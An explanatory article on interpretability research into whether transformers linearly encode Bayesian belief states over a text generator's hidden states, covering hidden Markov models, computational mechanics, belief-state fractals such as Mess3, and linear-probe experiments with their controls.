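# How language models represent the hidden state of the process that generates their text

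## Generators, transformers and the terms used to describe them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a single symbol) of a text. The source of the text is always in some state that affects what comes next. For example, a writer may be halfway through a quotation, or a chess game may have reached a certain position. The tokens usually reveal only part of this state, so good prediction requires an estimate of the rest. Since 2024, some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have investigated whether transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain such an estimate, what form it takes and how they compute it. The clearest evidence comes from small transformers and artificial sources of text, for which researchers can calculate the correct estimate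 exactly.

### The Zero-One-Random process

The first example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) is a simple source called the Zero-One-Random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts over. A stretch of its output might run 011010010011.

The process has three states, and each takes its name from the token that comes next. In S0 it emits a 0 and moves to S1. In S1 it emits a 1 and moves to SR. In SR it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and moves back to S0. Someone who reads the output sees only the bits, and since a 0 or a 1 can each come from two of the states, a single bit never settles where in the cycle the process is. A reader who starts at an arbitrary point has to narrow it down:

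| Tokens read so far | States the process may now be in |
|---|---|
| none | S0, S1 or SR |
| 0 | S0 or S1 |
| 1 | S0 or SR |
| 00 | S1 |
| 01 | SR |
| 10 | S0 or S1 |
| 11 | S0 |
| 100 | S1 |
| 101 | SR |

Three tokens are always enough for a reader to identify the current state, and two are often enough. After that, the reader always knows the state, because the states follow one another in a fixed order.

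Zeros and ones are equally common overall, so a reader who ignores the context faces one bit of uncertainty at every token. A reader who knows the state can predict two tokens out of three with certainty. The remaining token is a random bit, so the average uncertainty is one third of a bit per token, and no reader can do better than that.

### Hidden Markov models

The Zero-One-Random process is a small hidden Markov model, or HMM. An HMM has a set of hidden states and a vocabulary of tokens. At each step it emits a token and moves to a next state (possibly the same one), with probabilities that depend only on the state it is in. One matrix per token holds all of these probabilities:

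T(x)[i,j] = the probability of emitting token x and moving to state j, given that the process is in state i.

Many textbooks attach the token to the state. Here it belongs to the move between states, which is also the convention of *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) and of much other work on optimal prediction. For the Zero-One-Random process the two matrices, side by side, are:

| From state | T(0): to S0 | T(0): to S1 | T(0): to SR | T(1): to S0 | T(1): to S1 | T(1): to SR |
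|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SR | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |

Each row sums to 1 across both matrices, because the process always emits a token and moves to a state. To find the probability of any string, we multiply a row vector of starting state probabilities by the matrix for each token in turn, then add up the entries of the result. If each state has a starting probability of ⅓, the vector for the string 11 goes from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to (⅙, 0, ⅓) to (⅙, 0, 0), so the string has probability ⅙. A direct count gives the same result, because 11 appears only when the fixed 1 comes first, with probability ⅓, and the random bit after it is 1, with probability ½.

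HMMs are less restrictive than they look in this example. As Shai and colleagues point out, an HMM can represent any collection of token sequences, provided that it may have infinitely many states and that its statistics may change over time or differ from one sequence to another. An HMM that generates strings of matched brackets, for instance, needs a state for every possible depth of nesting. Saying only that text comes from an HMM therefore rules out almost nothing, and testable predictions require a particular HMM with particular matrices.

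A set of strings does not determine a single HMM either. Suppose the Zero-One-Random process draws its random bit one step early, as it leaves S1. SR then splits into two states, one that will emit a 0 and one that will emit a 1. The new HMM has four states and produces the same strings with the same probabilities, but its hidden state can now reveal the random bit before it is emitted, which no reader could learn from the earlier symbols. The hidden state therefore depends on which HMM is used to describe the process, and a predictor may not need to distinguish all of that HMM's states.

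### Hidden states, beliefs and activations

The word "state" has three meanings in this literature. One is the hidden state of the generator, the process that produces the tokens. For example, the Zero-One-Random process is always in exactly one of the states S0, S1 and SR, whether or not anyone is reading its tokens.

A belief state is the probability distribution over the generator's hidden states that an ideal observer, who knows the matrices, holds after reading the tokens so far. The blog post that preceded the paper by Shai and colleagues, also titled *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, gives the example of an observer who wakes up and sees a single 1. State S1 emits a 1 every time and SR only half the time, so the observer should assign a probability of two thirds to the process now being in SR and one third to S0. Another observer, who has been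 awake for longer, may know the state for certain, so their belief states can differ even though the generator is in the same hidden state for both. A belief state over three hidden states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Such a triangle is an example of a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a given number of outcomes. "Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about whether a network believes anything.

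Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. They form vectors, often with thousands of entries, and their definition does not refer to the generator. Confusingly, many papers also call them "hidden states". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, refers to "model hidden states" that encode features. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) is about a generator's hidden condition, but it uses "the hidden states" to mean the network's activations, from which it fits a regression to an ideal observer's beliefs about a hidden variable. From here on, "hidden state" means the generator's condition, and the network's vectors are called activations.

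The research question is whether, after a transformer has read some tokens, its activations contain the belief state that an ideal observer would hold about the generator's hidden state.

### How a transformer processes text

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it:

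stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This makes it the natural place to look for information the network has computed so far.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has one or more attention heads. At a given position, a head compares a vector computed there (the query) with vectors computed at that position and every earlier one (the keys), and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. It then adds up transformed copies of the residual streams at those positions, in proportion to the weights, and adds the sum to the current stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) applies a matrix, a simple nonlinear function and a second matrix at each position separately. Anything that depends on several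 tokens therefore has to arrive by attention, though an MLP can transform it afterwards.

After the last layer, another matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The network is trained on a large amount of text. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. On Zero-One-Random text, a network that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability has a loss of one bit per token, while one that has identified the process's current hidden state averages a third of a bit. The training data contain only the tokens, not the hidden states, the matrices or the beliefs, so if belief states appear in the activations, they result from training on prediction.

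### Terms for what researchers look for

A linear probe is a linear map that a researcher fits from activations to some quantity of interest. If it predicts the quantity well on new texts, the activations contain that quantity in an easily readable form. In the Zero-One-Random case, the probe would map the residual stream to the probabilities of S0, S1 and SR. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) stresses that even a very accurate probe shows only a correlation, and the network may not use what the probe finds.

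An intervention tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes some activations during a run and observes the effect on the output. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a model completing a sentence about where Rome is. When the researcher replaces one of its activations with the corresponding one from a sentence about Paris, the answer changes from Italy to France. For the Zero-One-Random process, one could take the run on 00, after which a 1 is certain, and insert activations from the run on 01, after which the next bit is random. If the changed activations carry the state that the network relies on, the predicted probability of a 1 should fall from 1 to 0.5.

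A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, and that the distance along that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. They have not agreed on a definition. Ferrando and colleagues describe a feature as a property of the input that people can interpret. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in the activations, not necessarily a single direction, that must both predict a concept and causally affect the model's behavior.

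Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are the most common tool for finding features without choosing them in advance. An SAE is a second, smaller network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the vector has entries. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and it has a direction and a strength that depends on the input. The standard training objective penalizes the squared error of the reconstruction and the total strength of the active latents. The second penalty keeps most latents at zero. The objective does not measure whether a latent matches a feature that the model itself uses.

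A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the best-known example, the induction circuit, one head copies information about each token into the position after it. A later head uses that information to find where the current token appeared before and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so given A B … A, the circuit predicts B.

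### Origins

The theory behind this research is older than the transformer. Computational mechanics grew out of physicists' attempts to recover the equations of chaotic systems from measurements, and took its present form in 1989. Its central rule, as Crutchfield (2017) sums it up in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, is to group together all histories that lead to the same predictions of the future. Each group is called a "causal state", and Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that a model made of these states is the smallest one that still predicts accurately. In artificial intelligence, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed predictive state representations in 2001, which replace hidden states with the probabilities of what could be observed next. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, showed that such models cover everything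 a finite HMM can generate and some processes that no finite HMM can. Meanwhile, from the early 1990s, other researchers had been extracting finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, from recurrent neural networks, which carry a single vector forward from token to token. The usual method, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), is to collect the network's vectors for many strings, group them into clusters and treat each cluster as a state. Barez and colleagues see a similarity between that work and today's search for circuits. In 2024, Shai and colleagues applied computational mechanics to transformers. They calculated how the belief states of small HMMs should be arranged in space, then found that arrangement in the activations of trained networks.

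### Why a prediction in advance matters

Much of interpretability works in the other direction. Researchers look inside a network, find something that resembles a concept they know, and then test whether the resemblance is meaningful. A flexible enough probe, for example, can learn a property itself instead of detecting it in the network, so some researchers, as Ferrando and colleagues recount, compare probes with controls fitted to randomized data. SAEs are also hard to verify, because nobody has the true list of a real language model's features to check the dictionary against. Barez and colleagues report a growing demand within the field for falsifiable, reproducible claims.

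A theory of optimal prediction lets researchers work out what a network should represent before they examine it. From the generator's matrices alone, they can calculate every belief state, which contexts lead to it and how far it lies from the others. If the activations lack that arrangement, the prediction has failed, and researchers can't save it by choosing a concept that fits better afterwards. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses HMMs for this reason, as a source of exact answers for testing accounts of what a transformer does. In the easy cases, however, an untrained transformer showed nearly the same transitions between states as the trained one, so a match there is little evidence of learning. A test of learning needs a prediction that an untrained network would not meet.

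All of this depends on knowing the generator. Nobody can write down the matrices for English, and Jerpelea remarks that if anyone could, there would be no need for large language models.

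## What a perfect predictor has to keep track of

The correct belief after any context follows from the generator's matrices by Bayes' rule, and the calculation shows how much a predictor must remember.

### The belief update

Let the row vector b be the current belief, so that b[i] is the probability that the generator is now in state i. The probability that it is in state i, emits token x and moves to state j is b[i] times T(x)[i,j]. Summing over i gives the joint probability of seeing x and ending up in j, which is entry j of the vector bT(x). Summing over j as well gives the total probability of x, or bT(x)1, where 1 is a column of ones. Bayes' rule divides the joint probability by the total:

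new belief = bT(x) / (bT(x)1)

The denominator is the observer's prediction for the next token, so the same calculation gives both the prediction and the update. For a longer context, the observer multiplies by one matrix per token and divides once at the end. An observer who starts reading at an arbitrary moment begins with the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the process spends in each state over the long run.

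For the Zero-One-Random process, with the states in the order S0, S1, SR, the starting belief is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the first token is a 1, multiplying by T(1) gives (⅙, 0, ⅓), and dividing by the sum, ½, gives the new belief (⅓, 0, ⅔). If a 0 follows, multiplying by T(0) gives (⅓, ⅓, 0), and dividing by the sum, ⅔, gives (½, ½, 0).

The same two tokens in the other order leave no uncertainty about the state. The first 0 changes the probabilities to (⅓, ⅔, 0), and the 1 then changes them to (0, 0, 1), so the process must be in SR.

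### Why the next-token distribution is not enough

The empty context, 10 and 01 lead to three different beliefs, but the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after each of them. They differ in what they imply about the bit after that:

| Context | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Next bit is 0 | Next two bits 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ½ | ⅙ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅙ |
| 10 | (½, ½, 0) | ½ | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
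| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |

A predictor that stores only its next-token distribution treats 10 and 01 alike. If the next bit is 0 in both cases, the process must be in S1 after 100, where the next bit is certain to be 1, and in S0 after 010, where it is certain to be 0. The predictor cannot get both right because it has discarded the information that separates the two cases.

The argument applies to any process. By the chain rule, the probability of a continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities. If a continuation has different probabilities after two contexts, at least one of those next-token probabilities must differ, so the difference between the contexts will matter for predicting the next token at some point. Shai and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why a model trained only to predict the next token would represent information about the entire future.

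### A machine whose states are beliefs

The beliefs and the updates between them form a machine of their own, the mixed-state presentation ("mixed state" is another name for a belief state). Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, give a procedure for building it. Begin with the stationary distribution, apply the update for every token that has a positive probability, add any new beliefs to the list, and repeat until no new ones appear. For the Zero-One-Random process the procedure stops at seven beliefs:

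| Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Probability of 0 | Belief after a 0 | Belief after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ½ | (⅓, ⅔, 0) | (⅓, 0, ⅔) |
| (⅓, ⅔, 0) | ⅓ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (⅓, 0, ⅔) | ⅔ | (½, ½, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (½, ½, 0) | ½ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | impossible |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | impossible | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1) | ½ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The first four beliefs are transient because an observer holds each at most once. The last three are the corners of the triangle, where the observer knows the state. Together, these three reproduce the original generator.

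In a mixed-state presentation, the current state and the next token always determine the next state, a property called unifilarity. The Zero-One-Random generator is also unifilar, which is why an observer who has identified its state never loses track of it. In many other HMMs, the same token can lead from one state to several others, so an observer who was certain of the state can become uncertain again.

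An observer may never become certain of a generator's state, even if the generator is unifilar. Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, gives the example of two coins with different biases, tossed alternately. Either coin can land either way, so no finite run of results proves which coin comes next, although the observer's uncertainty shrinks towards zero. The observer therefore passes through infinitely many beliefs, even though the generator has only two states.

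Mixtures of simple processes have a similar effect. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (Crutchfield, 2025) includes the example of two biased coins, one of which is picked at the start and tossed from then on. Predicting either coin alone requires no memory, but an observer who doesn't know which coin is in use has to keep a tally of the results. Shai and colleagues suggest that the people represented in a language model's training data resemble the components of such a mixture. A model would then have to infer both who is writing and what state that writer is in.

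### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

Causal states are defined only in terms of strings and their probabilities, so unlike belief states, they do not depend on the choice of HMM. In *Computational Mechanics*, two histories belong to the same causal state if and only if every future, of every length, has the same probability after both.

The groups can be found in stages. The first stage puts together all histories that give the next token the same distribution. The second splits any group whose members disagree about the next two tokens, the third does the same for three tokens, and so on. Applied to the empty context, 10 and 01, the first stage leaves all three in one group and the second separates them. (The formal definition uses infinitely long histories, and finite contexts that leave the observer uncertain correspond to additional, transient causal states.)

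No predictor can be as accurate as the causal states while storing less information. If a scheme groups histories from two causal states together, its prediction for that group is a mixture of two different distributions. Such a mixture has more entropy than its components have on average, so the scheme predicts less accurately. A scheme that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore only subdivide them, so it stores at least as much information. The amount of information the causal states store, called statistical complexity, is the entropy of the distribution over them. The Zero-One-Random process has three equally likely causal states, so its statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

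The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the epsilon-machine. It is always unifilar, because two histories that share a causal state still share one after the same token x is added to both. Otherwise some future would have different probabilities after the two extended histories, and x followed by that future would have had different probabilities after the original ones. The Zero-One-Random generator is its own epsilon-machine.

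### How repeated updating produces fractals

For most HMMs the procedure that stopped at seven beliefs never stops. A machine with two states, A and B, is enough to show why. It is a version of an example from Jurgens and Crutchfield:

| From state | Emit 0, go to A | Emit 0, go to B | Emit 1, go to A | Emit 1, go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | 0 | ⅙ | ⅓ |
| B | ⅓ | ⅙ | 0 | ½ |

If p is the observer's probability for B, the update formula reduces to two rules:

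after a 0: p becomes p/3

after a 1: p becomes p/3 + ⅔

Each rule shrinks the interval [0, 1] to a third of its length and places the result at one end. After one token, p lies in the first or last third of the interval. After two tokens it lies in one of four intervals of length 1/9, and after three in one of eight intervals of length 1/27. The limit of this process is the Cantor set, a fractal with uncountably many points and a gap in the middle of every piece. The latest token determines which third p is in, the token before that determines which ninth, and so on, so the position of p encodes the context.

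An iterated function system is a collection of maps applied repeatedly in random order. Every HMM defines one, with a map for each token, and the current belief determines each map's probability. With three hidden states, the maps act on a triangle of possible beliefs. In the Mess3 process, which Shai and colleagues used to train transformers, each of three states has a matching token. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) uses a version that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Every token maps the triangle onto a smaller one nearer to one corner. Each smaller triangle contains shrunken copies of all three, and so on without end,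 so the beliefs form a fractal.

The fractal disappears at special settings. If Mess3's next state doesn't depend on its current one, only the latest token matters and three beliefs remain. If all three tokens are equally likely in every state, they carry no information about the state, and the belief stays at the center of the triangle. Jurgens and Crutchfield point out that even the slightest departure from this second setting can produce uncountably many beliefs again, packed into a tiny region.

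### Why prediction can take more states than generation

A generator's next state can be picked at random, even if the output doesn't reveal it. A predictor has access only to the output, so it has to represent every degree of uncertainty about the generator's state that the output can leave. Three states are enough to generate Mess3's strings, but predicting them perfectly requires uncountably many. Jurgens and Crutchfield credit David Blackwell with discovering in the 1950s that even simple HMMs can require an uncountable set of beliefs.

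Blackwell was studying how random such a process is, which also determines the lowest loss a language model could reach. For a unifilar generator, this randomness is the uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the hidden states. That gives a third of a bit per token for the Zero-One-Random process. An earlier paper by Jurgens and Crutchfield, *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020), explains that no such formula exists for other HMMs, and averages over the beliefs instead. For those HMMs, averaging over the hidden states would give the loss of a reader who can see them, which is generally lower than a reader who sees only the text could achieve.

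In practice a predictor can only store beliefs to a limited precision. If it distinguishes beliefs at least ε apart, the number of beliefs it must track grows roughly as ε^(−d), where d is the fractal dimension of the set. For the Cantor set, d is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, so making the resolution three times finer doubles the number of beliefs. A limited context also keeps the number finite, because each context leads to at most one belief. With three possible tokens and contexts of one to eight tokens, there are only 9,840 contexts.

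The number of beliefs also depends on which continuations can occur. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with a hidden bit. An agent can either replace the bit with a fresh coin toss or leave it alone, and after either action it receives a noisy reading of the bit. If the agent can leave the bit alone any number of times in a row, there are infinitely many possible beliefs. If it follows a fixed program that never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, there are finitely many, and a predictor trained only on that agent's history would need no others.

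### Many generators for one process

In the two-state machine behind the Cantor set, the next token is a 0 with probability ½ whatever the belief, so the output is equivalent to fair coin tosses. Because the uncountably many beliefs all lead to the same predictions, the epsilon-machine has a single state and a perfect predictor doesn't need to remember anything. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe such cases as rare and easy to detect, but these cases show that a predictor does not have to represent the belief geometry of every HMM that could have produced its data.

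The Zero-One-Random process has a milder form of the same problem. In the four-state version, which draws the random bit early, an observer always assigns equal probability to the two states that replace SR. The beliefs are points in a tetrahedron, but they all lie on a flat triangular slice of it, in the same arrangement as the three-state beliefs up to stretching. If a linear probe can recover the three-state beliefs, a linear probe can therefore also recover the four-state beliefs. No probe can recover which of the two new states the generator is in, because the text doesn't contain that information.

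Two finite HMMs with r and s states generate the same process if they assign the same probability to every string of up to r + s − 1 tokens, a classical result that Wieczyński restates. For the two versions of the Zero-One-Random process, it is enough to check strings of up to six bits.

One of two ways to choose a canonical description from the many equivalent ones is to use the epsilon-machine, the smallest unifilar description, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Wieczyński notes that a non-unifilar HMM may be smaller, as is the case for Mess3.

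The second is based on linear algebra. Imagine an infinite table with a row for every past string and a column for every future string, in which each entry is the probability of the past followed by the future. The rank of the table, the number of linearly independent rows, is the smallest number of dimensions in which any model of this matrix form can generate the process. The two descriptions can differ greatly in size:

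| Generator | Hidden states | Causal states, not counting transient ones | Linear dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-One-Random | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero-One-Random, bit drawn early | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-state machine with Cantor-set beliefs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mess3, with the probabilities above | 3 | uncountably many | 3 |

For Mess3, the descriptions are compatible. A predictor must distinguish uncountably many causal states, but they are all points in a three-dimensional vector space. Because the probabilities sum to 1, these points lie on a two-dimensional plane within that space.

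This explains what it means to probe for "the" hidden state. A minimal linear description assigns each context a vector that determines the probability of every future. If one context's vector is halfway between two others, the probability it gives to any future is the average of theirs. According to Riechers and colleagues, this geometry is unique up to a linear transformation, so changing the description can change distances and angles but preserves straight lines and mixtures. A linear probe suits this geometry because it searches for the arrangement of vectors while allowing for such a transformation. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information needed to predict the future, and the probe expresses it in the coordinates of a chosen generator. This does not show that the network represents that generator's states rather than those of an equivalent one. Baltieri and colleagues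 recommend causal states as reference targets for interpretability because these states do not depend on a particular choice of hidden variables.

### States that are not probability distributions

If a process needs only a few linear dimensions, the coordinates do not have to be probabilities. A generalized HMM has a starting row vector, a matrix for each token and a fixed column vector in place of the column of ones. The probability of a string is still the product of the row vector, the matrices for its tokens and the column vector, and the update rule is unchanged. The entries can be negative or greater than 1, as long as no string has a negative probability and the probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to 1.

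The state of a generalized HMM is a vector in a convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Each point on the segment is a mixture of the two endpoints. In an ordinary HMM the set is a simplex whose corners are the hidden states, but in a generalized HMM it can have a curved edge.

Some processes need only a few of these dimensions but have no finite HMM. One example from the paper by Riechers and colleagues is the FRDN process, which has two tokens and a state with four coordinates. One token resets the state. Each repetition of the other rotates part of the state by a fixed angle, so during a long run of that token the state moves around a circle (in suitable coordinates). If the angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn, the state never repeats during the run.

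A finite HMM cannot reproduce this motion. In the same coordinates, its possible beliefs would form a polygon, and every update would have to map that polygon into itself. Rotation preserves area, so the rotated polygon would have to cover the original exactly, with each corner landing on a corner. But repeated rotation by an irrational fraction of a circle would take each corner to infinitely many places, and a polygon has only finitely many corners.

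In the Bloch Walk process, also from Riechers and colleagues, the state is a point in a disc of radius 1, starting at the center. Four tokens push the point up, down, right and left. If v is its vertical position, h its horizontal position and u about 0.27, the rules for the "up" token are:

probability of the token = (1 + uv)/4

new v = (v + u)/(1 + uv)

new h = −√(1 − u²) h/(1 + uv)

The first "up" token has probability ¼ and moves the point from the center to a height of 0.27. A second "up" immediately after it has probability 0.27 and moves the point to 0.51. The rules for the other tokens are the same apart from direction. Two numbers summarize everything in the past that helps predict future tokens, but no finite HMM generates this process. The rules come from measurements on a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, but the tokens are ordinary data and an ordinary computer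 can calculate the updates.

The states of certainty in a convex set are the points that are not mixtures of other points. A triangle has three, and each belief is a mixture of them in exactly one way. In the disc, every point on the edge is a state of certainty, and none is special. The center is an equal mixture of the top and bottom points, but also of the left and right points. A probe of a network trained on this process might recover the position in the disc, but there would be no list of hidden states to name and no single way to divide probability among them.

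*Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process* (Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter, 2022) constructs processes that have a finite generalized HMM but no finite quantum model, and therefore no finite HMM. Riechers and colleagues use one of them, which they call the Moon process. It has three tokens and needs only three linear dimensions.

### What the theory implies for transformers

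These results describe an ideal observer. A network has to learn the structure of the process from examples before it can infer the current state from a context, and it does neither perfectly. A network with slightly more than the minimum possible loss could merge beliefs that lead to almost the same predictions, and a theory of perfect prediction does not determine which beliefs it would merge.

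To predict the next token as well as possible, a recurrent network's state must contain everything in the past that is relevant to the entire future, because the network has nowhere else to keep this information. Shai and colleagues derive this result from a corollary in *Computational Mechanics*. A transformer can use attention to reread earlier positions, so it might leave a distinction in the earlier tokens until a later prediction depends on it. For transformers, Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that the information is present across the layers of the residual stream at each position.

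The theory also doesn't specify how a network encodes a belief. A network could transform its beliefs in a complicated but reversible way, which would preserve all the information but make it unreadable to a linear probe. It could also have too few dimensions for a linear copy of every belief over N states, which generally takes N − 1 dimensions. When a text depends on several hidden variables, N multiplies with each one. For board games or natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full simplex to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it.

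Perfect prediction does not require a linear encoding, even in a small case. The Random-Random-XOR process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the belief geometry linearly.

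## Reading belief states out of a network's activations

Accurate prediction does not require a linear encoding of beliefs, so only experiments can show whether trained networks have one. Shai and colleagues looked for one in small transformers, and later studies have reused their method with minor changes.

### The method

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences generated by Mess3, with the probabilities given earlier. The transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It was trained for a million steps, each on 64 newly generated sequences, and took at most ten tokens as input.

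They then ran every possible context through the trained network. With three tokens and lengths from one to ten, there are 88,572 contexts. For each context they recorded the residual stream at the last token and calculated the exact belief from the matrices. For example, if A, B and C are the tokens and each hidden state takes the name of its matching token:

| Context | Belief in state A | Belief in state B | Belief in state C |
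|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| BA | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The last step is a linear regression. Let a be the 64 activations for a context and b its exact belief. The regression finds the matrix W and the vector c that make the squared error in

b ≈ Wa + c

as small as possible, summed over all contexts. (A linear map with a constant offset, like this one, is called an affine map.) W has 3 × 64 entries and c has three, so the same 195 numbers have to work for all 88,572 contexts. Each context then gives one point, Wa + c, and the researchers compare the picture made by all the points with the exact belief geometry.

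### The Mess3 fractal and its controls

In the last layer, the points reproduced the fractal, including the gaps between its nested triangles. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of no more than about 0.02 in each probability. (Earlier in the network the activations form a fractal of a different shape, according to Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*.)

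A regression from 64 dimensions might be able to fit almost any shape. To test this, Shai and colleagues randomly reassigned the same beliefs to the contexts and repeated this 1,000 times. The target was still the fractal, but the regression now placed every point near the center of the triangle. When activations carry no information about the target, least squares can do no better than predict the average belief every time.

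They also fitted the map on a random 20% of the contexts and tested it on the other 80%, again 1,000 times. The fractal appeared in the held-out contexts with a similar error. Overfitting was unlikely for Mess3 anyway, because the map had few fitted numbers and there were many contexts.

A third control ran the regression on the network at several points during training. The early pictures lacked the detailed structure, which emerged gradually as the prediction loss fell. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the fractal, although on some other processes the regression has worked nearly as well on untrained networks as on trained ones.

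*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the Mess3 experiment with 16 networks and ten times as much training. In all of them, the probe's error and the excess prediction loss (the loss above the theoretical minimum) kept falling roughly as power laws, so every tenfold increase in training reduced each by a similar factor. But in a single network trained for 100 million steps, the probe's error reached a minimum, rose again and then began to level off.

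Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot represent the exact beliefs, so it converges to something close to them. If p is the end point of training, q the exact beliefs and g the network's current activations, all expressed in the same coordinates, then

squared error = |g − p|² − 2(g − p)·(q − p) + |q − p|²

Early in training the first term dominates, and the error falls steadily. At the end only the last term remains. If g approaches p from q's side, it passes close to q, and the error dips below its final value. This model predicted the leveling-off, but a simple fit did not match the measured curve. Still, the experiment suggests that exact Bayesian beliefs are only an approximation of what the network learns, even for Mess3.

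### How much the fractal proves

Shai and colleagues deliberately chose Mess3, a process whose belief states form a fractal, so one could object that they put the fractal there themselves. They answer that an intricate shape is a demanding prediction, which a network is unlikely to match by accident. Such shapes are also common. In the podcast interview Filan (2024), *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers, one of the researchers, explains that one should generally expect a fractal when a process's smallest generator is not unifilar.

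The reply and the shuffled regression both address the suspicion that the picture is an artifact of plotting. But the intricacy of the shape is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that tracks Mess3's hidden state accurately must pass through the same set of probabilities. The fractal will therefore appear wherever a network stores those probabilities linearly. The experiment shows that the transformer does store them linearly.

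Mess3 has another limitation as a test. From its matrices, the probability that the next token is A works out as

P(A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state A)

and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token distribution therefore determines the belief completely. A network that predicts Mess3 well must have the logarithms of these probabilities in its last layer, up to a shared constant, because those are the scores that the softmax needs. The belief is a linear function of the probabilities, not of their logarithms, so the success of an affine map was not guaranteed. Still, Mess3 cannot show whether a network tracks anything beyond the next token.

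### Random-Random-XOR: beliefs that the next token does not reveal

The Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR) has five hidden states. In one, it is about to emit the first random bit. In two others, it is about to emit the second, and the state records whether the first was 0 or 1. In the remaining two, it is about to emit the XOR of those bits, which is 0 in one state and 1 in the other. The generator is unifilar, and an observer can hold only 36 distinct beliefs about its state, so the beliefs do not form a fractal. Each belief is a probability distribution over the five states and takes four numbers to specify.

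The next-token distribution is a single number:

P(1) = (belief that the XOR bit comes next and is 1) + ½ × (belief that a random bit comes next)

Many beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. For example, one observer may know that the first random bit comes next, and another may know that the first bit was 0 and the second random bit comes next. Both assign a probability of ½ to the next token being 1, but they will make different predictions two tokens later.

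Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on RRXOR and fitted the same kind of regression. It failed on every layer taken alone, including the last. When they joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, the regression recovered the arrangement of the 36 beliefs.

To check that this arrangement contained more than next-token predictions, they compared the distance between each pair of points recovered from the network with the distance between the corresponding exact beliefs, and with the distance between the corresponding next-token distributions. For RRXOR, distances between the exact beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the recovered distances (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token distributions accounted for only 31%. For Mess3, both comparisons gave a high correlation, as the formula for P(A) implies.

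We would expect the regression's output to resemble beliefs more than anything else because it was fitted to them, but a regression cannot add distinctions that are missing from its input. If the activations had contained only the next-token distribution, the regression would have mapped all contexts with the same distribution to the same point, and the distances between its outputs could not have matched the distances between beliefs.

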